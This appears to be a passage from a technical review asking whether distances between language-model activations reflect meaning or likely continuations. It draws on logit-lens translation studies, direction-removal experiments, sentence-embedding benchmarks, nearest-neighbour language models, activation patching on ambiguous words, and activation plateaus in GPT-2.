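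A second experiment supports this reading. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 Chinese text from Wikipedia and applied the logit lens at each of its 32 layers. They compared the provisional probability of the actual next Chinese token with that of its English translation. The English word was more probable from about layer 17 to layer 31. In one example, the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to" should lead to a middle-layer activation closer to the English "write" than to its Chinese equivalent. In Baichuan-2, English text instead led to provisional predictions in Chinese. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, although its activations for translations were also similar to each other.

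So in these layers translations share, among other things, an expectation about the next word that does not yet depend on the language. Computer code gave a similar result. At 6,923 commas inside Python lists, the middle layers of Llama-2 gave the English word "and" a higher probability than the token that came next in the program. "And" is how an English sentence would continue the list, not a summary of the numbers so far. The usual divergences between next-token distributions miss such similarities.

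These observations cover only what the logit lens can detect, which may be a small part of the activation. The translation test also excluded many positions, because Wu and colleagues could use only those where the next token was a complete Chinese word with an entry in an English dictionary. Even when the English word is more probable than the Chinese one, both can be improbable.

For arithmetic, meaning and continuation are even harder to separate. The activations of "5+3" and "two plus six" were closer together than those of expressions with different values. The value 8 is arguably the meaning the two expressions share, but it is also what a model should write after an equals sign.

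### Removing the dominant directions

In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) tested several degrees of similarity instead of only comparing translations with unrelated sentences. The 1,200 test sentences, in English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, describe 40 properties from ten domains. Each property has two closely parallel sentences and four freely worded ones in every language. "The object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature" describe the same property, while a sentence about something warm belongs to the same domain but describes a different property.

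Godoy Ortiz ran the sentences through four models with roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters. For each layer, Godoy Ortiz averaged the activations over all tokens of a sentence and checked whether the average cosine similarities followed the order of relatedness. Every type of same-property pair had to be closer than every type of same-domain pair, and same-domain pairs had to be closer than pairs from different domains. Pairs within one language and pairs across languages had to fit the same order.

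Without any correction, this order did not hold at any layer in three models and held at only two layers in Gemma. The sentences grouped mainly by language. Godoy Ortiz then centred the activations and removed the directions in which they varied most. Removing up to three directions made no difference. The order first appeared with four removed, and the table shows the results with five removed (eight for Pythia).

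| Model | Layers in order of relatedness, after removal | Correct retrieval, before removal | Correct retrieval, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 21% | 0.175 | 0.401 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 0.225 | 0.608 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 76% | 0.346 | 0.726 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19% | 0.220 | 0.330 |

The retrieval columns test individual neighbours by taking a sentence in one language and using activations halfway through the network to find the sentence about the same property among 40 candidates in another language. Chance is 0.025, and even the uncorrected activations did 7 to 14 times better. All candidates were in the same language, so language could not separate them directly, but the dominant directions still disturbed their ranking. The halfway point was a poor choice for Gemma, which reached 0.700 at 35% of its depth.

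The need to remove several directions is consistent with Holmström and colleagues' finding that the two leading directions can account for nearly all the variance without identifying the language. The first few directions may reflect the rogue dimensions common in transformers, and language may become prominent only in later ones.

The grouping by language fits the continuation account, because English text usually follows an English sentence. But it could also come from the sentence's own English tokens, which are included when activations are averaged over all positions. The study didn't measure predictions, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show that meaning can be present in the activations without determining which ones are neighbours. In the raw space, a sentence's nearest neighbours would mostly be other sentences in the same language.

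The choice of distance made an even larger difference. Godoy Ortiz also used Mahalanobis distance, which divides the difference along each direction by how much all the sentences vary in that direction:

d(x, y)² = Σ (uᵢ · (x − y))² / λᵢ, summed over the leading directions uᵢ with variances λᵢ.

This distance gives a small difference in a direction where sentences rarely differ as much weight as a large difference in a dominant direction. Exact translations were the closest pairs, while free rewordings of the same property were the farthest apart, even farther than sentences from unrelated domains. This order held at 84 to 100% of layers, with no directions removed.

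Godoy Ortiz concludes that each meaning has a tight core surrounded by variation in wording. The evidence is stronger for the core than for the surrounding variation. When the variances came from sentences about other properties or domains, exact translations remained the closest pairs in all 92 configurations, but the full order held in only 41. A measure that gives every direction equal weight makes wording count for more than meaning, which is awkward for the semantic account. Kozlowski and colleagues found a milder effect in input embeddings, where a similar rescaling reduced the correlation with human ratings by about 20%.

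A second set of sentences tested what happens when a phrase becomes more specific, as when "report" becomes "audit report" and then "environmental audit report". For comparison, other phrases gained only typical details, as in "written dated report". Narrowing the meaning moved the activations farther from those of the original phrase, and different wordings of the narrower phrase lay closer together. Meaning alone could explain this, but a text about an environmental audit report also has fewer plausible continuations than one about a report.

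### Sentences

Search engines and similar systems often represent a sentence as one vector, called a sentence embedding, and treat nearby vectors as similar in meaning. The simplest way to get one from a language model is to take the last layer's activation at the last token. This works badly because unrelated sentences, like the merger and surgery passages, can have the same likely next word. After a full stop, for example, "The" or "It" is a good guess for almost any subject.

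Zhang and colleagues compared several alternatives on 14 tasks, including retrieval, clustering, classification and three collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The table gives the average score over all 14 tasks and the average rank correlation with the human ratings, both multiplied by 100.

| Vector for the sentence | Llama-2 7B, all tasks | Llama-2 7B, human ratings | Qwen-3 8B, all tasks | Qwen-3 8B, human ratings |
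|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activation at the last token | 33.1 | 53.1 | 23.9 | 36.2 |
| Activations averaged over tokens and selected layers | 33.1 | 34.3 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Activation at the last token of an "in one word" prompt | 43.6 | 76.3 | 41.8 | 69.5 |
| Value vectors averaged over tokens and the same layers | 52.3 | 66.8 | 51.6 | 67.5 |
| Attention output at the last token of an "in one word" prompt | 52.5 | 78.0 | 56.8 | 78.9 |

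The "in one word" prompt, called PromptEOL, places the sentence in the frame `This sentence: … means in one word: "`. The model must then predict a word that sums up the sentence. A sentence about an approved merger might lead to "acquisition", and one about a successful operation to "recovery". With this prompt, the correlation with human ratings rose from 53 to 76 in Llama-2 and from 36 to 70 in Qwen-3.

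This is good evidence for the continuation account at the end of the network. The sentence and the model stay the same, but distances between activations follow meaning much more closely once the next word depends on the sentence's meaning. Some of the gain may arise simply because every prompted text ends in the same quotation mark, while the plain sentences may end in different tokens. Using a prompt with the same ending to elicit something else, such as the sentence's first letter, would show how much of the improvement comes from prompting for meaning.

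Zhang and colleagues tried one other prompt, which asked the model to forecast the following tokens "in one word" instead of giving the sentence's meaning. They used the vector that attention adds to the residual stream, as in the last row of the table. With Llama-2, the correlation with human ratings was 76 for the forecasting prompt and 78 for the meaning prompt. With Qwen-3, the figures were 76 and 79. The forecasting prompt therefore worked nearly as well, but both prompts end in "in one word", and that phrase may be the main reason they work.

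### Value vectors

Zhang and colleagues' main proposal is to use value vectors instead of activations. A value vector is a normalised activation multiplied by a learned matrix, and attention passes these vectors between positions rather than the activations themselves. Averages of value vectors scored about 19 points higher than averages of activations from the same layers and tokens. The value vectors needed no prompt, although the prompted activations still did better on human ratings of similarity.

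Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the last activation has to predict the next token, while value vectors carry information that later positions may need. Consistent with this, a classifier predicted the next token 15 to 20 percentage points more accurately from activations than from value vectors.

A value vector can't contain anything missing from the activation, because the model computes it from that activation alone. In Qwen-3 it has only a quarter as many numbers. Its better results must therefore come from the normalisation and matrix that produce it, which change how much each direction contributes to the distance. Some scores for averaged activations are so low that dominant dimensions are a likely cause. On SciFact, which tests finding scientific evidence for a claim, averaged activations from Llama-2 scored 0.3 and value vectors 54.6. An average that gave later tokens more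 weight and used only the last layer scored 38.9. An ordinary average includes the first token, whose activation often has a few enormous values. A fairer comparison would first remove the dominant directions from the activations.

A fine-tuning experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about a million examples to bring matching texts together and push others apart. Averaged last-layer activations then scored 61.3 with Llama-2 and 61.4 with Qwen-3, compared with 62.1 and 60.8 for value vectors. Fine-tuning nearly closed the original gap. The original activations probably contained most of the information about meaning, but in directions that had little influence on distance.

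To test whether value vectors reflect longer continuations, Zhang and colleagues split long documents in two at a random point and tried to match each first part with its own second part. They averaged the vectors over all tokens in each part and repeated the test at every layer. Results for value vectors improved steadily with depth. Results for activations improved only in the earliest layers, then declined and recovered only partly. In the deeper layers, matching with value vectors was more accurate than matching with activations, whether the correct second part had to rank first or only in the top five or ten.

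Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that value vectors capture the continuation distribution. But the two halves of a document share a topic, a vocabulary and usually an author, so a vector that recorded only the topic would match them well without predicting anything. We can't tell from this result whether the vectors reflect meaning or continuation.

A more direct test measured how well different vectors predict tokens further ahead in 1,600 long texts. The last activation was best for the next token, while weighted sums of value vectors did better for later ones. But the weights came from the later positions, so they depended on text that could not have influenced the last activation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these weights would not be available when encoding a sentence on its own.

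### Meaning as a distribution over continuations

Liu and colleagues propose treating the meaning of a text for a model as the distribution of its possible continuations. Their continuation distance doesn't use activations. In the main experiments, they sampled 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each text. For "A man sliced a plastic bottle with a sword", one sampled continuation has the man pouring coloured water into the bottle. This continuation is still plausible after a sentence saying that the man used a sword to slice the bottle, but not after one saying that a dog is barking at a fly.

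The method matched human ratings far better than comparing next-token distributions did. With Falcon-7B, its average rank correlation with the ratings over seven collections of sentence pairs was 65.7 (again multiplied by 100), compared with 22.4 for next-token distributions. The method's correlation rose with model size, from 49.3 for GPT-2 to 66.6 for LLaMA-33B. SimCSE, an encoder trained specifically for sentence similarity, reached 76.3.

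Zhang and colleagues also used two of the seven collections, STS-B and SICK-R, in their experiments, which allows a rough comparison between outputs and activations.

| What is compared | Model | STS-B | SICK-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token distributions | LLaMA-13B | 18.2 | 40.8 |
| Last-layer activations at the last token | Llama-2 7B | 45.7 | 55.6 |
| Sampled continuations of up to 20 tokens | LLaMA-13B | 70.6 | 73.0 |
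| Activations after "in one word" | Llama-2 7B | 75.3 | 73.8 |

The models and scoring details differ, so only the large gaps mean much. Last-layer activations matched human ratings better than next-token distributions did, even though the model computes those distributions from the activations. This may be because the activations preserve differences among improbable tokens, which reflect the topic but hardly affect a comparison of probabilities. The activations matched human ratings less well than 20-token continuations did. On these sentences, looking beyond the next token brings the continuation account much closer to human judgements of meaning.

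In further tests on STS-B, longer continuations generally matched human ratings better, though most of the gain came within the first 20 tokens. The correlation fell from 74.7 to 49.4 when Liu and colleagues used the same 20 continuations for every pair instead of sampling new ones from the pair's two texts. Most differences in meaning evidently show up only in text that would plausibly follow at least one of the two sentences.

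Continuations can also represent relations that hold in only one direction, such as implication. "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" implies that a dog is barking, but not the other way round. The distance between two activations cannot represent this because it is the same in both directions. Liu and colleagues used Falcon-7B to compare which text's continuations fit the other better, and identified the direction of implication in 65.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. If continuations do capture meaning in this way, nearest neighbours can reflect only part of it.

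### What else shapes a continuation

Several things besides meaning affect what comes next, and the simplest is punctuation. "The dog ate the bone" means the same with or without a full stop, but a capital letter is likely to follow only when the full stop is there. Liu and colleagues added a full stop to every sentence that lacked final punctuation, which raised the average correlation with human ratings from 58.9 to 65.3 for LLaMA-13B.

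The format of the input also affects the results. LLaVA, a model that accepts images, usually described an image but continued a caption unpredictably, so an image of a boy among cattle and a caption with the same content had quite different continuations. The method's correlation with human ratings for such pairs was 57.1. Adding instructions that asked for a description in both cases raised the correlation to 67.6.

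Adding "This sentence implies" to the end of each sentence raised LLaMA-13B's average score from 65.3 to 77.8, slightly above SimCSE. The added words make the continuation depend more on what the sentence means and less on where it might have appeared. The size of the improvement suggests that ordinary continuations reflect much besides the sentence's meaning.

Style and speaker should have similar effects, although Liu and colleagues did not test them. "The patient has a fractured wrist" and "so my kid's gone and broken his wrist" could describe the same injury. The first might continue with a treatment plan and the second with a complaint about the waiting room. The two activations could differ somewhat under either account, but the continuation account predicts a larger distance. Pairs like this would make a good test because they keep both the language and the facts constant.

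Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raise a more philosophical objection in a 2020 argument that Liu and colleagues discuss. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside the text. On that definition, continuations can be evidence of meaning but can't constitute it. The objection matters little for comparing distances, since both sides can use human ratings, but more for whether the two accounts eventually become the same.

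### Do the accounts still differ at long horizons?

Two contexts with exactly the same distribution of continuations at every horizon probably don't differ in any meaning that later text could reveal. If they did, someone could ask about the difference later in the text, and the answers would differ. But two contexts can mean the same thing and still have different continuations, because they differ in language, style or speaker. A complete description of the possible continuations, like a belief state, therefore makes more distinctions than meaning does.

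Lengthening the horizon does not remove these extra distinctions. Two copies of a detective story might differ only in whether the butler is left-handed. They may have the same likely continuations for a hundred pages, until the detective examines the knife. A translation of the story differs from the original in nearly every token from the start, so even over a long horizon it would remain much farther away than the copy with the altered clue, although the clue changes who committed the murder and the translation leaves the plot unchanged.

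The two accounts would agree only if researchers grouped continuations by meaning and ignored wording. The middle layers may do something similar, since Wu and colleagues found English predictions inside models reading Chinese. But to count an English continuation and a Chinese one as the same, a researcher must already know that they mean the same thing. The continuation account would then depend on semantic similarity, which it was supposed to replace.

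## Predicting the next word from stored neighbours

If nearby activations have similar continuations, the words that followed a context's neighbours should help predict what follows the context. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built a language model on this idea in *Generalization Through Memorization*. This tests the continuation account one token ahead, using the words that came next in real texts instead of the model's own predictions.

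### How neighbours vote

An ordinary trained language model first reads a large collection of text. At every position, a program saves a vector for the context (the key) together with the token that came next (the value). For WikiText-103, this gives 103 million pairs. For a new context x, the program finds the k nearest keys, and each votes for its own next token. Khandelwal and colleagues set k to 1,024 and gave closer neighbours more weight. With dᵢ for the squared Euclidean distance to neighbour i,

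p_kNN(y | x) = Σ exp(−dᵢ) over neighbours followed by y / Σ exp(−dᵢ) over all k neighbours.

The final prediction mixes this vote with the model's own probabilities:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x).

On WikiText-103, λ = 0.25 worked best. Suppose the new context is the merger passage, which ends in "the CEO said the deal was", and it has three neighbours, whose distances are made up for this example.

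| Stored context | Next token | d | exp(−d) | Share of vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…the surgeon said the procedure was" | complete | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.51 |
| "…the chairman said the sale was" | final | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.31 |
| "…the builder said the roof was" | complete | 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.19 |

The neighbours give "complete" a probability of 0.69. If the model alone gives it 0.20, the mixture gives 0.25 × 0.69 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.32. If the model gives "done" 0.30, the mixture gives it 0.225, because "done" doesn't follow any of the neighbours. The surgeon example counts just as much as it would if its topic were the same.

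### The original result

Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Their 16-layer transformer had a perplexity of 18.65 on WikiText-103. Using stored neighbours reduced this to 16.12. Adding a cache that also retrieved from earlier in the test document reduced it to 15.79, a record at the time and 2.9 points better than the original model, with no further training.

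The stored text was the model's own training data, so the improvement did not come from new information. Distances were also useful for text outside the training data. A model trained on 100 million tokens reached a perplexity of 13.73 when it retrieved neighbours from 3 billion tokens, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion. Matching the last few words could not explain the gain on WikiText-103, because adding a model based on counts of short word sequences improved perplexity by only about 0.2.

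These results are good evidence that neighbours carry information about the next token, but they don't show that neighbours lack a shared meaning. A purely semantic space could produce the same results, since passages with similar meanings often continue with the same word.

### Which vector works best

Khandelwal and colleagues compared several vectors from the last layer as keys. The table gives perplexity on the validation text.

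| Key | As it stands | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Input to attention | 17.14 | 16.76 |
| Input to the feedforward network | 17.06 | 16.06 |
| Output of the layer | 17.07 | 17.01 |
| No neighbours | 17.96 | |

The best key was the activation between the last attention step and the last feedforward network. Keys from the second-last layer showed a similar pattern, with slightly worse results. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that attention contributes more to representing the context, while the feedforward network is used mainly for prediction. They report no results for middle layers.

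The layer's output did worse in the table, although distances generally track predictions more closely towards the end of the network. The table measures how much the neighbours add to a prediction that the model already computes from that output. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) trained a new output matrix on each vector to separate how well the vector predicts alone from how much it adds to the model. The layer's output predicted the next token better on its own, with a perplexity of 20.92 against 22.58 for the feedforward input, but the feedforward input did better when its predictions were mixed with the original model's, with 20.35 against 20.69. The best key may therefore not be the one whose neighbours most often share a next token.

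Normalising the feedforward input improved its score by one point, although normalisation removes little information. Like other changes of scale, it can change which contexts are neighbours. It also changes the size of the distances, and when these are very large, exp(−d) puts nearly all the weight on one neighbour. Khandelwal and colleagues tuned λ for each key but did not adjust for the size of the distances, so the scores may understate how well some keys' neighbourhoods predict the next word.

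### Did the neighbours share a topic?

In one example, a passage about a New Zealand rugby team breaks off after "impact on the", and the next word is "development". The model alone gave this word a probability of 0.124, and the neighbours gave it 0.998.

| Subject of the stored passage | Next word | Share of vote |
|---|---|---|
| The captain of the same team | development | 0.998 |
| A club in a new sports competition | district | 0.00012 |
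| A sportsman's record | game | 0.000034 |
| A series of games with anime and manga adaptations | development | 0.0000009 |

The nearest passage shared both the topic and the next word. Of the other three, the two about sport were closer than the one about the game series, although only the game-series passage had the right next word. This order slightly favours the semantic account, but a single recorded word is weak evidence of the whole next-token distribution, since "game" could easily have followed in all four passages.

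In another example, a text about a mushroom broke off after "In age, it". All four neighbours shown were about fungi, and they had similar weights. Their recorded next words differed ("develops", "generally", "has" and "can"), but most of these words could have followed any of the passages.

In an example from *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024), the question asked for the total number of musical instruments in a list. The neighbours came from passages about routes, passwords and scheduling, each of which continued with a number. This fits the continuation account, although the stored texts may not have included anything closer in topic.

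None of these examples is typical, because Khandelwal and colleagues chose cases in which the neighbours predicted better than the model, and Geng and colleagues chose failures. Neither study measured how often neighbours share a topic.

Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, found that the method helped most when the nearest neighbour was very close. They measured closeness by the distance between vectors and called it "semantic similarity", which assumes that this distance tracks meaning. A count of shared words, weighted towards rare ones, was nearly as useful for deciding how much to trust the neighbours, giving a perplexity of 15.54, compared with 15.50 for vector distance.

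They also removed stored passages that shared eight or more consecutive words with the test text. On WikiText-103, perplexity rose from 16.12 to 18.05, so only about a quarter of the original gain remained. Much of that gain evidently came from near-copies, which share wording, topic and continuation. On a collection of books, where near-copies are rarer, about 85% of the gain remained. The book results are therefore better evidence that passages that are not near-copies can be neighbours and share a next word.

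### What explains the gain

Xu and colleagues examined the method's components using their own 268-million-parameter model. Adding stored neighbours reduced the model's perplexity from 21.75 to 19.17, and three factors helped explain the improvement.

- **A second vector.** The new output matrix on the feedforward input recovered about 55% of the gain, without storing or retrieving any contexts.
- **Approximate search.** Searching millions of keys exactly is slow, so the method uses compressed vectors and sometimes misses the true neighbours. Surprisingly, exact search was worse, with a perplexity of 19.74. Xu and colleagues attribute an improvement of about 2.6% to approximation.
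- **Temperature.** Dividing the distances by a suitable number before taking exponentials improved perplexity by up to 3.7% in some settings.

The percentages for search and temperature refer to perplexity, not to shares of the gain, and the factors overlap. At the default temperature, approximate distances appeared to help a lot. At the tuned temperature, exact distances were better with the full collection, and the remaining advantage of approximate search came from its choice of neighbours. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not establish, that a less exact search keeps the method from overfitting its training text.

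Exact search still achieved more than three quarters of the gain, so neighbours are useful even without approximation. The second vector is a more serious problem for the original argument, because more than half the improvement can come from next-token information in that vector, without any comparison between contexts. The size of the gain therefore does not measure how strongly neighbourhoods track continuations.

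The rest of the gain seems to depend on individual stored contexts. Results kept improving as the collection grew, but giving each vocabulary token up to nine learned vectors instead of one hardly helped. This may be because contexts with the same next token lie in many separate places, as Abrahao's measurements on Pythia also suggest, and a few vectors per token would miss many of them.

In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) ruled out another explanation, that the model's last layer can't express the mixed predictions. For each mixed prediction, they searched for a final vector that would reproduce it. These vectors gave a perplexity of 16.76, compared with 16.92 for the mixture. The model could therefore have made nearly the same predictions, but training had not led it to do so.

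They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sentences about invented villagers, such as "[villager], who [description], is the parent of [child]". The test sentences left out the description. The model often failed to predict the child, and adding stored neighbours improved its predictions. Contexts with the right next word were apparently nearby even when the model's own prediction was poor. Semantic similarity and shared continuations can both explain this, because the full and shortened sentences name the same person and state the same relationship.

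### How often neighbours have the same next word

*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the neighbours included the correct next token. The tests used GPT-2 XL, about 117 million stored contexts, and articles with many rare words. With 1,024 neighbours, the correct token was nearly always included if it occurred at least 100,000 times in the stored text, but less than half the time on average if it occurred fewer than ten times.

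Nishida and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps with common tokens, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that it helps with rare patterns. But common tokens are also easy to find by chance. A random sample of 1,024 contexts would include a token with 100,000 occurrences about 58% of the time. "Intoxicated" occurred only five times in the stored text, so a random sample would include it about 0.004% of the time, yet it appeared among the neighbours in 60% of tests. The method may be of little use for predicting rare words, but their contexts are still far closer together than expected by chance.

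When a stored context's next token occurred fewer than ten times in the collection, the context's nearest neighbour usually had a different next token. This is weak evidence against the continuation account, because at most eight other contexts had the same next token. Compression weakens the evidence further, since it distorted the keys for rare tokens more than those for common ones.

A comparison with neighbours chosen by word meaning comes closer to separating the two accounts. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) tested whether two GPT-2 models gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. For sentences with relative clauses and rare words, using neighbours raised the larger model's accuracy from 0.41 to 0.70. When the keys were replaced with sums of ordinary word vectors, which reflect the words' meanings but not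 their order, accuracy was mostly no better than without neighbours, and often worse.

The useful neighbours shared more than word meanings. Sentence structure mattered most, which makes sense because grammar restricts what can come next. This counts against a simple semantic account in which neighbours merely contain related words. It doesn't rule out an account based on the meaning of the whole sentence, because a sum of word vectors can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Liu and Kim also acknowledge that their tests do not cleanly separate meaning from structure.

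### Where the method fails

Lower perplexity did not lead to better writing. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, asked three English teachers and editors to compare continuations from GPT-2 with and without neighbours. The evaluators preferred the version without neighbours 51% of the time. Adding neighbours lowered average perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases.

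Both can be true because of the mixing formula. With λ = 0.25, neighbours that miss the correct token entirely reduce its probability by a quarter, a loss of 0.29 nats. In the rugby example, the neighbours would raise the probability of "development" from 0.124 to 0.34, a gain of about 1 nat, which is enough to offset more than three complete misses.

As the models wrote longer texts, the predictions from the neighbours also became less certain, and faster than the models' own predictions did. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that generated text gradually moves away from anything in the stored collection. The nearest context may then be too far away to have a similar continuation.

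Geng and colleagues tested Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Neighbours from a suitable collection still reduced perplexity, for example from 9.70 to 9.32 for Llama-3, but accuracy on reasoning tasks mostly fell slightly. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, one model correctly answered "Tesco" without neighbours but answered "Asda" with them. The retrieved passages were about British supermarkets, and one introduced Asda as a "supermarket giant". Geng and colleagues say that the method is sensitive to syntax but not to the meaning of the question. However, the neighbours did share the question's topic. They did not reflect the difference between a large chain and the largest one, which determines the correct next word.

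Retrieval errors were only part of the problem. Geng and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When they added the test questions and answers to the stored text, accuracy rose from 25% to 50%, so the method still got half the questions wrong even though the right answers were available.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The voting method is still used for translation, where *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation* (2025) works on speeding up the search. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses stored contexts and their next tokens to trace parts of a model's output to source texts.

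Other methods train a network to reproduce the next-word predictions obtained from stored neighbours, which avoids searching a large collection for every word. In *MLP Memory* (2025), the network takes the context's vector as input. *Memory Decoder* (2025) and *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) instead train a separate transformer that reads the original text, and use retrieval only to prepare its training data.

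According to *Memory Decoder*, the votes typically give non-zero probability to only two or three tokens out of 50,257. This could mean that most neighbours have the same next word, as the continuation account predicts. But the paper also notes that a few very close neighbours can dominate the vote, in which case the others may have different next words without visibly affecting the result. An unweighted count of the neighbours' next words would distinguish these possibilities.

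## Moving and swapping activations

A correlation between distance and prediction doesn't show that the distance affects the output, because two activations may differ mainly in directions that later layers don't use. To test for an effect, researchers change an activation while a model is running and compare the new output with the original. Haim and McNamee did this in their calendar experiments. Other researchers have swapped activations between sentences that use a word in different senses, and have moved activations a long way with almost no effect on the output.

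### The logit lens and activation patching

"The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money" share the word "bank", but the words before it differ. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so each sentence produces 12 activations at "bank".

With the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, a researcher can skip layers 7 to 12 and apply the final normalisation and unembedding directly to layer 6's activation. If the top token already suits only one kind of bank, layer 6 contains the information needed to choose that token.

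Activation patching changes the model's computation. The researcher runs the model on the river sentence and saves the activation at "bank" after layer 6. They then run it on the money sentence, replace the activation at "bank" after layer 6 with the saved one, and let layers 7 to 12 run as usual. If the model now makes the prediction it would have made after "The steep bank", the layer 6 activation is enough to determine the difference between the two predictions. If the prediction hardly changes, later layers must get the information from elsewhere, probably the word "local", which the patch leaves in place.

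### Words with two senses

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra tested three models on homonyms such as "bank" and on words that have gained a newer meaning, such as "mouse". For each pair of sentences, they measured the cosine distance between the activations at the ambiguous word and the KL divergence between the logit-lens predictions. They also swapped the activations and counted how many of the ten most likely tokens then matched the other sentence's top ten.

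The table gives the results for homonyms in early, middle and late layers. Distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models. Some divergences were infinite in Llama, so the table gives divergences for Llama and Qwen as ranks scaled from 0 to 1.

| Model | Distance | Divergence | Match after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 → 0.22 → 0.17 | 2.1 → 10.7 → 16.5 nats | 34% → 78% → 97% |
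| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 → 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.14 → 0.46 → 0.82 | 31% → 76% → 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 → 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.14 → 0.53 → 0.89 | 24% → 68% → 95% |

The distance between the two senses peaked in the middle layers and then fell, while the divergence between the predictions kept rising. Scott and colleagues conclude that late activations still distinguish the senses, as the swaps show, but that cosine distance no longer reveals the distinction well.

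A control on Llama compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In late layers, the median distance was 0.19, versus 0.48 for homonyms, so position and grammatical role alone do not explain the homonyms' separation.

### Distance across layers and within one layer

Activation distances were no smaller in late layers than in early ones in any of the three models, although the paper describes the late layers as where predictions differ most and activations differ least. In Qwen's final layer, the distance rose again to 0.50, close to the 0.53 for all the other layers.

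A fall in distance from one layer to the next is also weak evidence about neighbourhoods, which depend on comparisons within a layer. Suppose three pairs of contexts have distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in a middle layer and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in a late one, while their divergences rise from 1, 2 and 3 nats to 5, 8 and 12. The average distance falls as the average divergence rises, but in both layers the pairs have the same order by distance as by divergence. The continuation account is about this ordering, which the study did not measure. Haim and McNamee did measure it, and found that distance and divergence were positively correlated in late layers.

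Scott and colleagues kept only sentence pairs whose predictions differed by more than 0.5 nats, or by more than 1 nat for the swaps, so their sentences also couldn't have been used to check whether pairs with similar predictions lie closer together. At least two of the listed pairs can't have met the threshold at the ambiguous word. For example, "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical through "pen", so the activations and predictions there are identical too. Either Scott and colleagues compared predictions at a different position, or their list contains mistakes.

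The rise in divergence is also hard to interpret. In early layers, the divergence may be low only because the logit lens misses much of what the activations contain. In late layers, longer activations may inflate it. The paper describes multiplying each activation by the unembedding matrix but doesn't mention normalising the activation first. Activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, as Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*.

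Two contexts with logits of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) have a divergence of 0.42 nats. Making both activations ten times longer without changing their direction raises the divergence to 10 nats but leaves the cosine distance the same. The infinite values for Llama and the average of 16.5 nats for GPT-2 would be surprising for ordinary next-word predictions, which are rarely so certain in the middle of a sentence. If Scott and colleagues did leave out the normalisation, some of the rise in divergence would come from length alone.

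The high match after late swaps is almost guaranteed. Swapping the activations after the last layer swaps the predictions, however similar the two activations were. One layer earlier, only one attention step could still bring back information from the original sentence. The match of 68 to 78% in the middle layers is more informative, because it means that the vector at the ambiguous word already contains most of what distinguishes the two predictions.

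None of this separates the two accounts, because the two senses of a word also lead to different next words.

In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set a layer's activations to zero and measured the effect on later layers. In Llama, the average distance between the senses fell by only 4 to 14%, while the divergence between predictions fell by 95 to 100%, so the activations apparently stayed apart while the predictions became almost the same. But Llama's original divergences were so extreme that almost any disturbance might have caused a large percentage fall. A vector of zeros is also unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

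### Activation plateaus

Smaller, more gradual changes give clearer evidence that activations can differ without much effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, changed the activation at the last position of ten-token web passages in GPT-2 Small, just after the first layer. They rotated it towards a randomly chosen direction while keeping its length constant:

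x(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + û sin θ),

where x̂ is the activation's original direction and û is a perpendicular direction, both of length 1.

The KL divergence from the original prediction barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The researchers call this flat stretch a plateau. At 40 degrees, the cosine similarity to the original activation is 0.77, and the vector has moved by about two-thirds of its own length. When the researchers instead started from a random vector with realistic statistics, the divergence rose immediately.

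Heimersheim and Mendel propose error correction as the explanation. Many researchers think that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, with only a few active at a time, so the features interfere slightly with one another. The model would then need to suppress small amounts of noise. A random rotation adds a little noise to thousands of features, and later layers may remove most of it. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that the explanation may be more trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely when given vectors unlike those it normally produces.

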